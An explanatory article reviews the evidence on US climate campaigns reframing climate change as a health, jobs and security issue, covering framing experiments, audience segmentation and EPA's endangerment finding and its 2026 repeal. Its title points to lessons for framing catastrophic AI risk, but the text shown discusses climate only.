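# What climate campaigns' health, jobs and security framings teach about framing AI risk

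## What does it mean to reframe climate change, and when did campaigners do it?

Campaigners at first presented climate change as an environmental problem, pointing to melting ice, rising seas and stranded polar bears. From the mid-2000s, many of them, especially in the United States, tried reframing it as a danger to health and national security, and described cutting emissions as a source of jobs. They hoped to reach people whom environmental appeals had not moved.

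Two decades of experiments, elections and laws now provide evidence on whether reframing climate change worked, though most of it is American and may not apply elsewhere. That evidence also interests people who worry about catastrophic AI risk, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. They can talk about catastrophe directly or, as climate campaigners did before them, talk about things the public already ranks highly, such as jobs, and hope that concern about those carries over to catastrophic risk.

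### One power plant, four messages

*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of framing. Equivalence frames give the same information in different words, such as "two-thirds of voters favour the policy" and "one-third of voters oppose it". Emphasis frames stress one true aspect of an issue over others. For example, a politician can say that homelessness deprives children of safe housing, or that it raises the cost of emergency shelters. The health, jobs and security framings of climate change are emphasis frames.

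A coal-fired power plant sends carbon dioxide, soot and sulphur up its chimney. An environmental campaigner would say that the carbon dioxide warms the planet and thins the Arctic ice. A health campaigner would talk about the soot that children downwind breathe, and perhaps about heatstroke in hotter summers. Someone making the jobs case would point to the electricians and builders who could find work replacing the plant with wind and solar power. A retired general might say that the carbon dioxide adds to droughts and floods in countries that are already close to collapse. All four are telling the truth, and all may want the same plant closed.

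They describe slightly different problems, though. Carbon dioxide causes most of the warming, and a filter that catches soot lets carbon dioxide through. Cleaner air is a co-benefit of closing the plant (a benefit of cutting emissions besides reduced warming), but a town can get much of it without closing the plant.

Opposing sides can also use the same frame. *Communicating Climate Change* (Nisbet, 2009), an early argument for reframing, makes this point about the economy. The Republican consultant Frank Luntz had advised lobbyists and members of Congress to emphasize the economic damage that climate action would do, which he called the "emotional home run". "Green jobs" uses the same economic frame to argue for climate action. Because coal plants also employ people, opponents can readily respond with the counter-frame, or rival message, that "climate policy kills jobs".

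### Words, messengers and policies

People use "reframing" loosely, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Sometimes they mean that the same speaker describes the same policy in new words. Shellenberger and Nordhaus, two consultants to environmental groups, criticized this approach in their essay *The Death of Environmentalism*. Tips at the time included avoiding "climate change", because Americans like change, and "global warming", because warming sounds nice. They complained that the underlying proposals remained as technical and uninspiring as before.

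Campaigns sometimes change who delivers the message. The WE campaign, which Al Gore launched in 2008, put the Democratic Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, in an advertisement with a former Republican Speaker, Newt Gingrich. Researchers call the effect of who delivers a message, apart from what it says, a source cue. This effect could be large. In an April 2026 survey, 65% of registered US voters trusted their primary care doctor as a source of information about global warming, against 46% for national news organizations (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026, *Climate Change in the American Mind*). A doctor who talks about asthma and coal smoke changes both the messenger and the message, so if the audience responds well, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

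Sometimes campaigners change the policy itself. In *Remarks to Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming*, Ringo (2007) spoke to Congress for the Apollo Alliance, a coalition of unions, businesses and environmentalists. Ringo wanted tougher fuel-economy rules to come with money for carmakers to retool. A cap-and-trade system, which limits emissions and lets companies trade permits, would help pay for clean energy and jobs. The whole plan would cost $300 billion over ten years and, by the Alliance's estimate, create more than 3 million jobs. Ringo said openly that there would be enough public support only if all Americans came out winners. Combining climate measures with other measures in one proposal is called policy bundling. Voters may support a bundle because they want the factory money, which is a good reason to vote for it, but their support then tells us very little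 about the effect of framing.

### From green jobs to energy bills, 2004 to 2026

Campaigners faced an American public split by party over climate change. Nisbet described "two Americas", in which a growing majority of Republicans questioned climate science while a growing majority of Democrats accepted it. The gap remained after researchers allowed for education and knowledge.

The other was that hardly anyone ranked climate change first. In January 2009, 30% of respondents to a Pew Research Center poll called it a top priority, which placed it last of 20 issues. In another poll a month earlier, 1% said the new president and Congress should put climate change or the environment first, while more than 40% said the economy. Shellenberger and Nordhaus had already complained that support for action was wide but "frighteningly shallow", and that the environment never made most Americans' top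 ten worries. If the public would not give climate change a higher priority, campaigners could try linking it to an issue people already ranked highly.

The main dates run as follows.

- January 2004: the Apollo Alliance launched with a plan for 3.3 million jobs and energy independence within ten years. It had the support of 17 of the largest US unions, according to AltEnergyMag's *New Study Finds Strategic Investments in Clean Energy and Efficiency Would Create* (2004).
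- Autumn 2004: Shellenberger and Nordhaus released their essay, which set off what the Breakthrough Institute's *The Death of Environmentalism*, a page from the think tank they co-founded, recalls as a firestorm.
- 2007: Ringo took the jobs case to Congress, and the CNA Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US military, published the report that coined "threat multiplier", the idea that warming worsens existing sources of instability and does not cause conflict alone.
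- 2008: both presidential candidates promoted green jobs, and US intelligence analysts produced an assessment of climate change and security.
- 2009: Nisbet recommended the public health frame alongside the economic one.
- 2010 and 2014: the Pentagon wrote climate change into its Quadrennial Defense Review, a four-yearly statement of strategy.
- 2022: Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which joined clean-energy subsidies to a promise of American jobs.
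- 2025 and 2026: the second Trump administration quickly reversed many of these policies, as Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reported. Campaigners turned to energy bills, with "affordability" the new buzzword in US politics, as Covering Climate Now's *Americans Care About Climate Change More Than You Think* (2026) put it.

The health frame is the hardest to date because it has no launch event. Nisbet traced it to the start of the 2000s and thought it appealed because people already know about asthma, allergies and heatstroke, and because it shifts the pictures from the Arctic to the local neighbourhood. The security frame was more deliberate. In a 2014 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Joshua Busby recalled activists in the mid-2000s looking for new ways to describe the issue to broaden their coalition.

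### Wider support, backlash and narrower policy

A reframing has widened support if people who did not back climate action before now do. Most Democrats already back it, so the most informative evidence is whether Republicans and undecided people change their minds. Experiments can detect such changes over minutes or weeks. Detecting longer-term changes requires looking at polls over many years, elections, and whether laws outlast a change of government.

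Long-run polls on the partisan divide over climate look discouraging. Insurance Journal reported Pew figures from March 2026 in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal action on climate. The gap had never fallen below 51 points in the ten years Pew had asked the question. But nobody knows how wide it would have been if campaigners had kept to environmental messages, such as the threat to polar bears, so these figures alone don't show that the reframings failed.

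Backlash can mean two things, and each needs different evidence. One is the backfire effect, in which a message moves its audience away from the position it argues for, compared with a control group. If conservatives read an article about climate and security and then reject climate policy, that alone doesn't show a backfire effect, because they may have rejected it just as firmly before reading the article. The other is political backlash, in which opponents organize around a counter-frame, campaign on it and repeal policies. The evidence for political backlash is votes and bills, and it is usually harder to show that the framing provoked them.

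A reframed campaign can win support for a narrower policy that addresses health, jobs or security but leaves emissions roughly unchanged. The simplest example is a soot filter on a coal plant. Busby worried that the security frame, with former generals and admirals leading the effort, would probably produce more adaptation (coping with warming) but not more mitigation (cutting the emissions that cause it). The Pentagon's plan of that year dealt with matters such as protecting bases and supply lines. Narrower policy is the easiest outcome to miss because the polling can look excellent. Detecting it requires reading statutes, budgets and agency plans to see what they do about emissions.

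All three can happen together. A message might win over the undecided, enrage a minority and still end in a law about filters.

### How to read a survey experiment

Much of the evidence on persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign a sample of adults to different messages. One group might read an article about climate change and health, while a control group reads something neutral or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the message.

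If 52% of the control group and 56% of the health group support a limit on power-plant emissions, the effect is 4 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.5 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

Many studies measure answers on a scale and report a standardized effect, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual answers). If the control group averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale, the group that read a health article averages 4.7, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* = (4.7 − 4.5) / 2 = 0.1. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. With an effect of 0.1, a randomly chosen reader of the health article would be more supportive than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the article had no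 effect. When roughly half the public supports a policy, an effect of this size corresponds to a shift of about 4 percentage points in support.

There is a complication peculiar to emphasis frames. Brugman reports the objection that their effects may not come from framing alone, since the messages differ in content. Someone who reads that warming spreads disease may have learned a new fact, where the researcher meant only to shift attention. A climate campaigner need not care which it was. It matters a good deal more to anyone hoping to carry the lesson to another subject, where the facts available to teach are different. (The defence of studying emphasis frames is that politicians and journalists really do talk this way.)

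A change in support, meaning which side people take on an issue, is also different from a change in salience, meaning how high they rank it among their concerns. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2025) measured both in November 2025 for *Climate Change in the American Mind*. Among registered voters, 59% preferred a candidate who supports action on global warming and 13% preferred one who opposes it, while 1% chose global warming as their single most important voting issue. The 2008 poll that Nisbet cited also found 1%, with a differently worded question.

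The same 2025 survey shows how shallow agreement can be. After reading a short description of the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, a Republican proposal to charge importers for the carbon pollution from producing their goods, 78% of voters supported it, but only 2% had heard even a moderate amount about it. Legislators risk little by ignoring a majority like that. Nisbet notes that intensity of opinion predicts whether people write to their representatives or attend meetings. If an experiment measures only support, a framing can appear successful without making opinions any more intense.

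### The Six Americas

Political party is a crude way to divide an audience. In *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns*, Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2011) surveyed 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and used 36 measures of belief, involvement, behaviour and policy preference to group people who answered alike. They settled on six groups, which researchers now call the Six Americas.

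| Group | Share of US adults, 2008 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% | Convinced, worried and already changing their own lives |
| Concerned | 33% | Convinced and in favour of a strong response, but less involved |
| Cautious | 19% | Think warming is a problem, without certainty or urgency |
| Disengaged | 12% | Have hardly thought about it and could easily change their minds |
| Doubtful | 11% | Split on whether it is happening; many suspect natural causes |
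| Dismissive | 7% | Actively engaged, and mostly sure that it is not happening |

Group membership accounted for 41% of the variation in support for a set of emissions policies, while political ideology alone accounted for 12%. The gap is partly because the researchers used people's broader policy preferences to form the groups. Still, the groups show a difference that party labels hide. Neither the Disengaged nor the Dismissive support climate campaigns, but the Disengaged have no settled view to defend.

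The sizes of the groups have changed since. In *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal put the Alarmed at 26%, up from 15% in 2014, and the Cautious at 18%, down from 23%. The Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive stayed about the same size over that decade. Campaigners had to reach those three groups and the Cautious if the new frames were to do more than encourage existing supporters.

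The Dismissive are also hard to study. Brian Kennedy of the Pew Research Center told Resources Radio, a podcast from the think tank Resources for the Future, that a typical phone survey has 1,000 to 2,000 respondents, while Pew's samples of nearly 10,000 let it look closely at smaller groups. Framing experiments divide their respondents further, by message. If 1,000 people were split evenly among three messages, and the Dismissive made up the same share as in 2008, about 23 Dismissive people would read each message.

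## Did the health frame win over people who doubted or ignored warming?

The theory behind the health frame was that almost everyone cares about their own and their children's health, whatever they think of environmentalists. Health problems were familiar and local, as Nisbet had argued, and doctors were trusted messengers. Neha Dewan of the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds research on climate and health, called health "personal, proximal, relevant" and, politically, "depolarising", quoted in Changemakr Asia's *Climate Health Risks Drive Stronger Public Support for Government Action*.

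Experiments support part of this. Health messages usually raise support for climate policy compared with no message, and people in the middle of the Six Americas respond to them fairly well. There is much less evidence that they reach the Doubtful and the Dismissive, and hardly any that they get people to act politically.

### Who carried the message

Health organizations took up climate change in earnest around 2008. The theme of that year's National Public Health Week in the United States was "Climate Change: Our Health in the Balance", and World Health Day had a similar theme. The World Health Organization (WHO) also wrote a work plan whose first aim was to make people aware of the health effects. Medical journals ran special issues, and an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* warned of a "global health catastrophe" if countries failed to cut emissions. Maibach, Nisbet and colleagues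 described this activity in *Reframing climate change as a public health issue* (2010) and added that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet tested whether the frame worked.

The effort then grew. University College London leads the Lancet Countdown, a regular report on climate and health, with the WHO and 71 academic institutions and UN agencies. The WHO now wants the world to treat protecting health as the strongest reason for climate action, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Lancet Countdown published a new report on health and climate change*. American medical societies formed a consortium on climate and health. In 2026 a European commission chaired by a former prime minister of Iceland asked governments to treat warming as a "global health emergency".

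In interviews for *Advancing and integrating climate and health policy in the United States*, people who work on national policy said the health frame could appeal to conservatives, especially if campaigners stuck to local harms that were already happening. Campaigners also had much left to tell the public, since 61% of Americans in 2014 had still given little or no thought to how warming might affect health, according to *Communication research to improve engagement with climate change and human health*.

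### An essay and two highlighter pens

Maibach and colleagues ran the first test in the summer of 2009. They interviewed 70 American adults, ten to thirteen from each of the Six Americas. Most were tourists on the National Mall in Washington or shoppers at an outlet mall in Maryland. Near the end of the interview, each person read a one-page essay on warming and health, marking anything especially clear or helpful in green and anything confusing or unhelpful in pink.

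The essay had 18 sentences, so scores could run from +18 (every sentence marked green) to −18 (every sentence marked pink). The Alarmed averaged about 9 and the Dismissive about −5. The Concerned and the Cautious also marked clearly more green than pink, while the result for the Disengaged fell just short of statistical significance. The Doubtful showed no evidence of a positive response. When the interviewers asked for general reactions, only the Alarmed and the Concerned were clearly favourable, and about a third of the Dismissive's comments called the essay biased or alarmist.

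One result was more encouraging. Part of the essay described health threats, such as heatwaves and West Nile virus, and a later part described the health benefits of cutting emissions. Five of the six groups liked the benefits better, and the gap was widest among the Dismissive. All six reacted well to sentences about cleaner air and about towns where it is easier to walk, cycle or catch a train. (They were cooler on eating less beef.)

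The benefits came second in the essay, so readers may simply have come to like it more as they read on.

The study also had no control group, so it cannot show whether an environmental essay would have done worse. Someone who marks a sentence about cycle paths in green may want cycle paths and still think warming is a hoax.

### Hope and anger

A larger experiment followed in December 2010. Researchers randomly assigned 1,127 Americans, from a nationally representative online sample, to read one of three articles of about 610 words. Each article described the risks of warming and the benefits of acting on it in terms of the environment, public health or national security. Readers then clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful and the ones that made them angry.

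The health article drew the most hope overall and the security article the least, though the difference between frames was only marginally significant. A review of 54 studies, *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026), lists the experiment among those that found no effect on hope. The pattern was clearer within the audience groups. The Cautious, Disengaged and Dismissive found more hope in the health article than in either of the others, while the Concerned found the most in the environmental one. The most popular hopeful passage, which 57% of the health readers clicked, was about redesigning towns for walking, cycling and public transport.

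The security article provoked the most anger and the health article the least. The Doubtful and the Dismissive were both angriest at the security article. Two sentences annoyed them most. One reported that the Pentagon had called warming a "key issue" for national security in its strategy review, and the other called limiting warming a "win-win". The researchers suggested that these readers may have felt that someone was using a value they cared about to promote a cause they rejected. They may also not have believed the claims.

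The experiment shows that the security article angered doubters more than the health article did. This is sometimes taken as proof that security messages backfire, but the experiment had no group that read nothing, and its main results concern emotions. The groups were also small, with 161 Dismissive respondents in total, or roughly 54 for each article.

### Why hope is not the same as support

*The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* reports a strong association between feeling hopeful about tackling warming and supporting climate policy. But the influence could run in either direction, since people who already favour a policy have more reason to feel hopeful about it. Anger is even harder to interpret, because an Alarmed reader may be angry at the damage and a Dismissive reader at the article. To find out whether a message changes support for a policy, researchers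 have to ask about that support directly.

One team did so in a series of online studies, published in 2014, of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small tasks. They first asked 402 people to choose the best reason to burn less fossil fuel. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to choose health over climate, but the most conservative overwhelmingly chose neither. Yet when they gave the same people a statement about either health or climate, the two statements produced equal support for action.

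The researchers suspected that the words "fossil fuel" were putting conservatives off. In a second study, with 397 people, conservatives agreed more readily that pollution harms health when the statement left out coal, oil and gas. So in the third study, with 794 people, they referred only to "air pollution". This time conservatives were more in favour of reducing it after reading about health, while liberals were more in favour after reading about climate. The same split appeared for government policies in general, but it was not statistically significant for an actual regulation on the fuel efficiency of cars.

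That is a real change in policy attitudes among conservatives. But the question was about reducing air pollution, which soot filters alone can do. The frame had also been narrowed until it left out both warming and its main cause. Liberals moved the other way, so the net gain would depend on the audience.

A fairer comparison keeps the policy fixed and changes only the reason for it. *Towards an understanding of when non-climate frames can generate public support*, by researchers at the universities of Exeter and Bath, did this with a plan to reduce car use. Support was significantly greater when the justification was health, according to a summary by Uppalapati, Campbell and colleagues (2025) in *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*.

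### Beyond the United States

In October 2020 researchers surveyed 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw five pairs of short messages and chose from each pair the one that would make them more likely to support climate policy. The messages varied at random in their theme (health, environment, economy or migration), in whether they described a threat or an opportunity, and in the place and date they mentioned.

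Environmental messages did well in all five countries, which counts somewhat against the idea that environmental appeals had lost their effect. Health messages did well everywhere except Germany, where the result was not statistically significant. Economic messages made no significant difference overall, and messages about migration did badly in every country.

People who were unconcerned about climate change made up 25% of the American sample and less than 17% elsewhere. Health messages did better than average with them, mainly because of the Chinese and American respondents. Among unconcerned Americans, economic messages helped too, and environmental ones did worse than average. This is some of the best evidence for the original theory.

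It could only compare the messages with each other, though, because respondents had to pick one from every pair. The average message would have won half the time even if every respondent had opposed climate policy. The migration frame did worse than the other frames, but the results don't show whether it was worse than no message at all. Respondents were also predicting what would persuade them, during a pandemic that had made health a widespread concern.

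A trial in late 2025 did include a control group that read nothing. The Climate Opinion Research Exchange, a British research group, tested 16 messages on more than 30,000 people in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa, with funding from Wellcome. Twelve messages were about health, and the other four covered subjects such as nature and jobs, according to ThePrint's *Health vs. Heat* (2026). The Global Climate and Health Alliance's *Health-framed messages are twice as effective at shifting people's attitudes* (2026) reports in its text that health messages shifted attitudes twice as often as the others, which is a different claim from the one in its title. If six of the twelve health messages and one of the four others beat the control group, health messages would have worked twice as often, even if each successful message moved opinion by a single point.

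The trial is good evidence that the frame can work outside rich English-speaking countries. It is weaker evidence about doubters, because more than 80% of the public in the four countries was already concerned. In India, a message about jobs and the economy did as well as one about access to healthcare. Dustin Gilbreath, the lead researcher, pointed out that audiences had heard the economic arguments many times, while the health ones were probably newer to some. If novelty explains part of the effect, that part may fade.

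### Which results survive

In the experiments Chan and colleagues reviewed, health messages increased policy support in four of five comparisons with a group that read no climate message. Compared with environmental messages, they did better in five comparisons and no differently in four. These counts don't show how large the effect is, which would take pooled estimates. The studies are also rather poorly reported. Only 8 of the 44 randomized trials met at least three of the reviewers' five quality criteria. The others often fell short because the papers left out details such as how randomization was done.

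The review found mixed evidence on whether the health frame is less partisan. Six studies found that its effect did not vary by party. Two found that health messages raised support among Republicans but not Democrats, possibly because Democrats had less room to move. Kotcher (2018), in *How Americans Respond to Information About Global Warming's Health Impacts*, blamed partisan news and misinformation for the divide between liberals and conservatives. Similarly, Uppalapati and colleagues report that information about health harms raised worry and perceived risk most among moderates and people who were "somewhat conservative". These groups are useful to reach, but they do not include the Dismissive.

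These experiments mostly present one side. In an experiment by McCright and colleagues, which Uppalapati and colleagues also describe, the health frame's effect did not hold up, especially among conservatives, when Americans also read a message denying climate change. A campaign would usually face such messages.

There is less support for the claim that health works because it is *personal*. In the five-country survey, messages about harm to "you personally" did worse than average in Germany, India and the United Kingdom and made no significant difference in China or the United States. Messages about the whole world did better than average in four of the five countries. Distance can still matter, since Republicans in another American experiment were less supportive of climate action when the victims lived abroad. Perhaps people respond to harm in a community they recognize but would rather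 not think about harm to their own health.

### Do doctors make a difference?

Most Americans say they trust their doctors on this subject, and *The Impact of Public Health Messages on Audience Engagement* (2025), a research review, presents health professionals as important messengers for people with little concern about climate. But people can tell a pollster they trust doctors without being persuaded by them. To measure how much the messenger matters, an experiment would have to compare the same words coming from a doctor and from someone else.

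*Calling attention to opponents of climate action in climate and health messaging*, the best-known recent experiment with health professionals, surveyed 2,201 American adults in February 2022. One group read nothing. The other four read warnings about health attributed to concerned health professionals, and three of those warnings also blamed fossil fuel executives, politicians or both. Naming opponents increased support for climate policy and people's stated intention to campaign for it. Since every message came from health professionals, the experiment provides very little evidence on whether they persuade people better than other messengers would. The result also gives some reason to doubt the hope that talking about health would take the politics out of climate change.

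Kotcher, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Advocacy messages about climate and health are more effective*, showed 7,596 American adults different combinations of health risks, health benefits of climate solutions, and calls to action to see which would motivate people to contact Congress. Of the three, information about solutions worked best on its own, as Uppalapati and colleagues report, but messages with all three did substantially better than those with one or two. This fits the green-ink results from 2009, though the study measured only what people said would motivate them.

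A randomized trial published in 2025 and funded by a German university examined doctors' advice on diet and transport that benefits both patients' health and the climate. People found the advice more acceptable when it mentioned only health than when it mentioned both health and climate. The gap was widest among those who were cautious or doubtful about climate change. Doctors' authority may not extend far beyond medicine, at least among the people campaigners most wanted them to reach. However, the trial measured acceptance of the advice, not support for climate policy.

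### What people did afterwards

Few studies have measured political action, and their results are discouraging. Chan and colleagues found four randomized trials that recorded whether people took a step such as clicking through to a petition. In two, health messages made no difference. In the other two, they made people less likely to act than standard climate messages did. Naming opponents, which had raised support and intentions, did not change what people did. Among 335 members of the Canadian Parliament, health messages did no better than environmental ones at prompting posts about climate on Twitter.

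In a US experiment by Levine and Kline, reading about risks to their own health made people more concerned about climate change but less willing to sign a petition to end fossil fuel extraction. According to Uppalapati and colleagues, the researchers' explanation is that being reminded of their own frailty made people feel less able to spend effort on politics. This is plausible, and it would help explain why personal messages did badly elsewhere.

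The weakness extends beyond health messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that six of ten popular messages moved Americans' attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points and none increased donations.

Health messages did reliably get people to protect themselves. After reading about air pollution and health, people were more likely to take precautions, such as checking the air quality or closing the windows. In an experiment on dengue fever, a disease that warming helps to spread, a message about the public health risk made people keener on a hypothetical vaccine but did not increase average support for climate policy. These reactions are sensible, but like narrower policy, they can reduce the harm to health without slowing warming. An air purifier, for example, removes soot from the air in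 a home but, if anything, slightly increases electricity use.

In surveys, the share of Americans who expected wildfire smoke to become a greater health risk in their community over the next decade rose from 26% in 2014 to 54% in 2020. Uppalapati and colleagues report that the Alarmed, Concerned, Cautious and Disengaged all learned a good deal about climate and health over those years, while the Doubtful and the Dismissive learned little or nothing. The four groups that learned more may have learned as much from fires and heatwaves as from any campaign.

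## What did health arguments do for climate law and regulation?

A legal argument about health gave the US government most of its power to limit greenhouse gases. Congress never passed a general cap on them, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on the Clean Air Act. That law is aimed mainly at smog and soot, but it covers pollution that endangers "public health or welfare".

That basis stayed in place for sixteen years. In February 2026 the second Trump administration withdrew it for cars and trucks, and in September it proposed to do much the same for power plants. Lawsuits over the February decision are at an early stage.

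### From the Clean Air Act to the endangerment finding

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the EPA administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". To regulate greenhouse gases from cars, EPA therefore had to establish that the gases count as air pollutants, that they endanger health or welfare, and that new cars contribute to the danger.

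It took eight years to settle whether greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Environmental groups petitioned EPA to regulate them in 1999, and the Bush administration refused in 2003, partly because it thought the act did not give it that power. Massachusetts and other states sued. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act, and that EPA could decline to regulate them only for reasons grounded in the act. Massachusetts had standing to sue because it was losing coastline, and illness hardly figured in that argument. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) points out that the court did not tell EPA what to conclude about the danger.

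In December 2009, EPA issued its endangerment finding. The agency concluded that six greenhouse gases together endanger public health, through effects such as hotter heatwaves and worse smog, and public welfare, through damage to coasts, water supplies, farms and forests. It also concluded that emissions from new vehicles contribute to this pollution. Some objectors had argued that "public health" should cover only direct effects, such as those of breathing in a poison, and that carbon dioxide does not harm the lungs at outdoor concentrations. EPA rejected that definition, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

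EPA issued the first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010. It relied on much of the same evidence to regulate power plants under section 111, which has a similar test. Its Clean Power Plan of 2015 aimed to cut the power industry's carbon dioxide emissions to 32% below the 2005 level by 2030. The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that EPA could not use section 111 to push the industry from coal to other sources of power. The industry met the target anyway by about 2019, largely because gas had become cheap. In 2024 the Biden administration took a different approach and required new gas plants and existing coal plants to control 90% of their carbon pollution, according to Earthjustice's *Trump's EPA Rolled Back the 'Endangerment Finding.' We're Taking Them to Court* (2026).

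### How much of this was framing?

EPA's lawyers wrote about health because the Clean Air Act required a finding on health or welfare, and they would have had to do so even if campaigners had never mentioned health. The judges who upheld the finding were applying a legal test, so their decision is not evidence of whether health messages persuade voters.

EPA could probably have rested the whole finding on welfare, because the test is health *or* welfare and the act defines welfare to include effects on weather and climate. Using both was prudent, and it also gave politicians something better to say in public.

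In 2014, President Obama promoted the Clean Power Plan in a weekly address recorded at a children's hospital in Washington, where he talked about children with asthma. Cutting carbon dioxide would help those children eventually, since hotter weather makes smog worse. But most of the plan's promised relief by 2030 would have come from cutting other pollutants from the same chimneys. Opponents noticed that the plan's supporters were presenting a co-benefit as its main purpose.

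### Counting co-benefits

US agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules. For air pollution, EPA models how a rule would change emissions and how much less pollution people would breathe as a result. It then uses epidemiological studies to estimate how many deaths the rule would avoid. EPA assigns those avoided deaths a dollar value using the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people pay to reduce small risks. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives a simplified example: if people will pay $10 on average to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the value is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million for each death avoided.

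Much of the benefit in these estimates comes from reducing fine particles (PM2.5, those less than 2.5 micrometres across). EPA estimated that in 2030 the Clean Power Plan would bring benefits worth $34 billion to $54 billion a year. Reduced warming accounted for $20 billion. The remaining $14 billion to $34 billion, or 41% to 63% of the total, came from cleaner air, mostly from less fine-particle pollution.

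The estimated cost was $8.4 billion a year, so on these figures the benefits of cleaner air alone justified the plan. The $20 billion in climate benefits also exceeded the cost, but only if benefits to the whole world were counted. A government working group had earlier put the American share of climate benefits at 7% to 23%, which would be $1.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Counting only that share, the plan needed the benefits of cleaner air to justify its cost, and they made up at least three-quarters of the remaining total. The first Trump administration did exclude the global benefits from its main estimates when it replaced the plan.

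Opponents had already attacked co-benefits in a dispute over EPA's 2012 rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The rule would cost about $9.6 billion a year. The mercury benefits that EPA could value in dollars came to only $4 million to $6 million, while the co-benefits, almost all from cutting fine particles, were $37 billion to $90 billion. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that EPA should have considered cost before deciding whether to regulate. It left open whether the co-benefits could count in that decision.

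The first Trump administration said the particle benefits should not determine the decision. Its analysis for the proposed revision excluded them from the comparison as ancillary, according to Resources for the Future. In 2020 the administration concluded that regulating these emissions was not "appropriate and necessary", though it left the limits in place. The Biden administration reversed that conclusion in 2023.

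Opponents of counting side benefits have a respectable argument. Congress wrote separate provisions for soot, with their own procedures and limits. If an agency can justify a mercury rule almost entirely by its effect on soot, it can use mercury rules to impose nearly any cost and avoid those limits. On economic grounds, though, I think the case for counting side benefits is much stronger, because saving a life is just as valuable when the law was written for another purpose. Counting every side cost but leaving out side benefits would also bias the result.

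### A scrubber on a coal plant

Burning less coal nearly always cleans the air. As with the soot filter, though, cleaner air need not mean less carbon dioxide.

Suppose a plant burns a million tonnes of coal a year, and the coal is 2% sulphur and 65% carbon by weight. Burning it produces about 40,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The owner installs a scrubber, which sprays the exhaust with wet limestone. The limestone reacts with the sulphur dioxide to form gypsum. If the scrubber removes 95% of the sulphur dioxide, only 2,000 tonnes escape. That is a large gain for people downwind, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles in the air.

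The scrubber does not remove carbon dioxide. It slightly increases emissions, because limestone gives off one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of sulphur dioxide it captures. Here that adds about 26,000 tonnes, or 1%. The pumps and fans also use some of the plant's electricity. Sulphate particles reflect sunlight, so removing them exposes some warming they had masked. An owner who has just paid for a scrubber also has a reason to keep the plant open.

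Something similar happened across the United States between 1990 and 2005, when power plants cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by about a third by using scrubbers and low-sulphur coal, while their carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 30%. The sulphur cuts were a success for public health, and a campaign that had asked only for clean air could have declared victory despite the rise in carbon dioxide.

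Other measures serve both aims. Replacing the coal plant with wind and solar power removes both the sulphur and the carbon. Electric buses remove exhaust from the street, though their climate benefit depends on how the electricity is made. Fixing gas leaks helps with both because methane warms the planet and helps form ozone, which damages lungs. Drew Shindell and colleagues estimated in 2012 that 14 measures against methane and black carbon (a dark component of soot) could reduce warming by about 0.5°C by 2050 and prevent 0.7 to 4.7 million early deaths a year. Long-term warming would still depend mostly on carbon dioxide.

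EPA's climate rules avoided the scrubber problem. Health was part of the legal reason for acting, but the rules limited greenhouse gases themselves, so a company could not comply by cleaning up only the sulphur.

### The repeals of 2026

President Trump ordered a review of the endangerment finding on his first day back in office. In its draft repeal of July 2025, EPA challenged the science, drawing on a report by five contrarian scientists picked by the energy secretary. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine replied that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reported that EPA had dropped its challenge to the science by the final rule of 12 February 2026.

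EPA's remaining arguments were legal. It argued that "air pollution" in the act means only pollution with local or regional effects, that cost should be considered in an endangerment decision, and that any one group of American vehicles adds too little to global warming to justify regulation. If the courts reject all three arguments, EPA's fallback is that regulating would be futile. The repeal ended every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles but left the standards for ordinary air pollutants unchanged.

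The administration advertised savings of $1.3 trillion. Guillén and Chemnick found that EPA's main analysis also projected almost $1.5 trillion in costs, mostly for fuel and repairs, not counting harm to health or the climate. EPA did find a net saving under some alternative assumptions, such as cheaper fuel.

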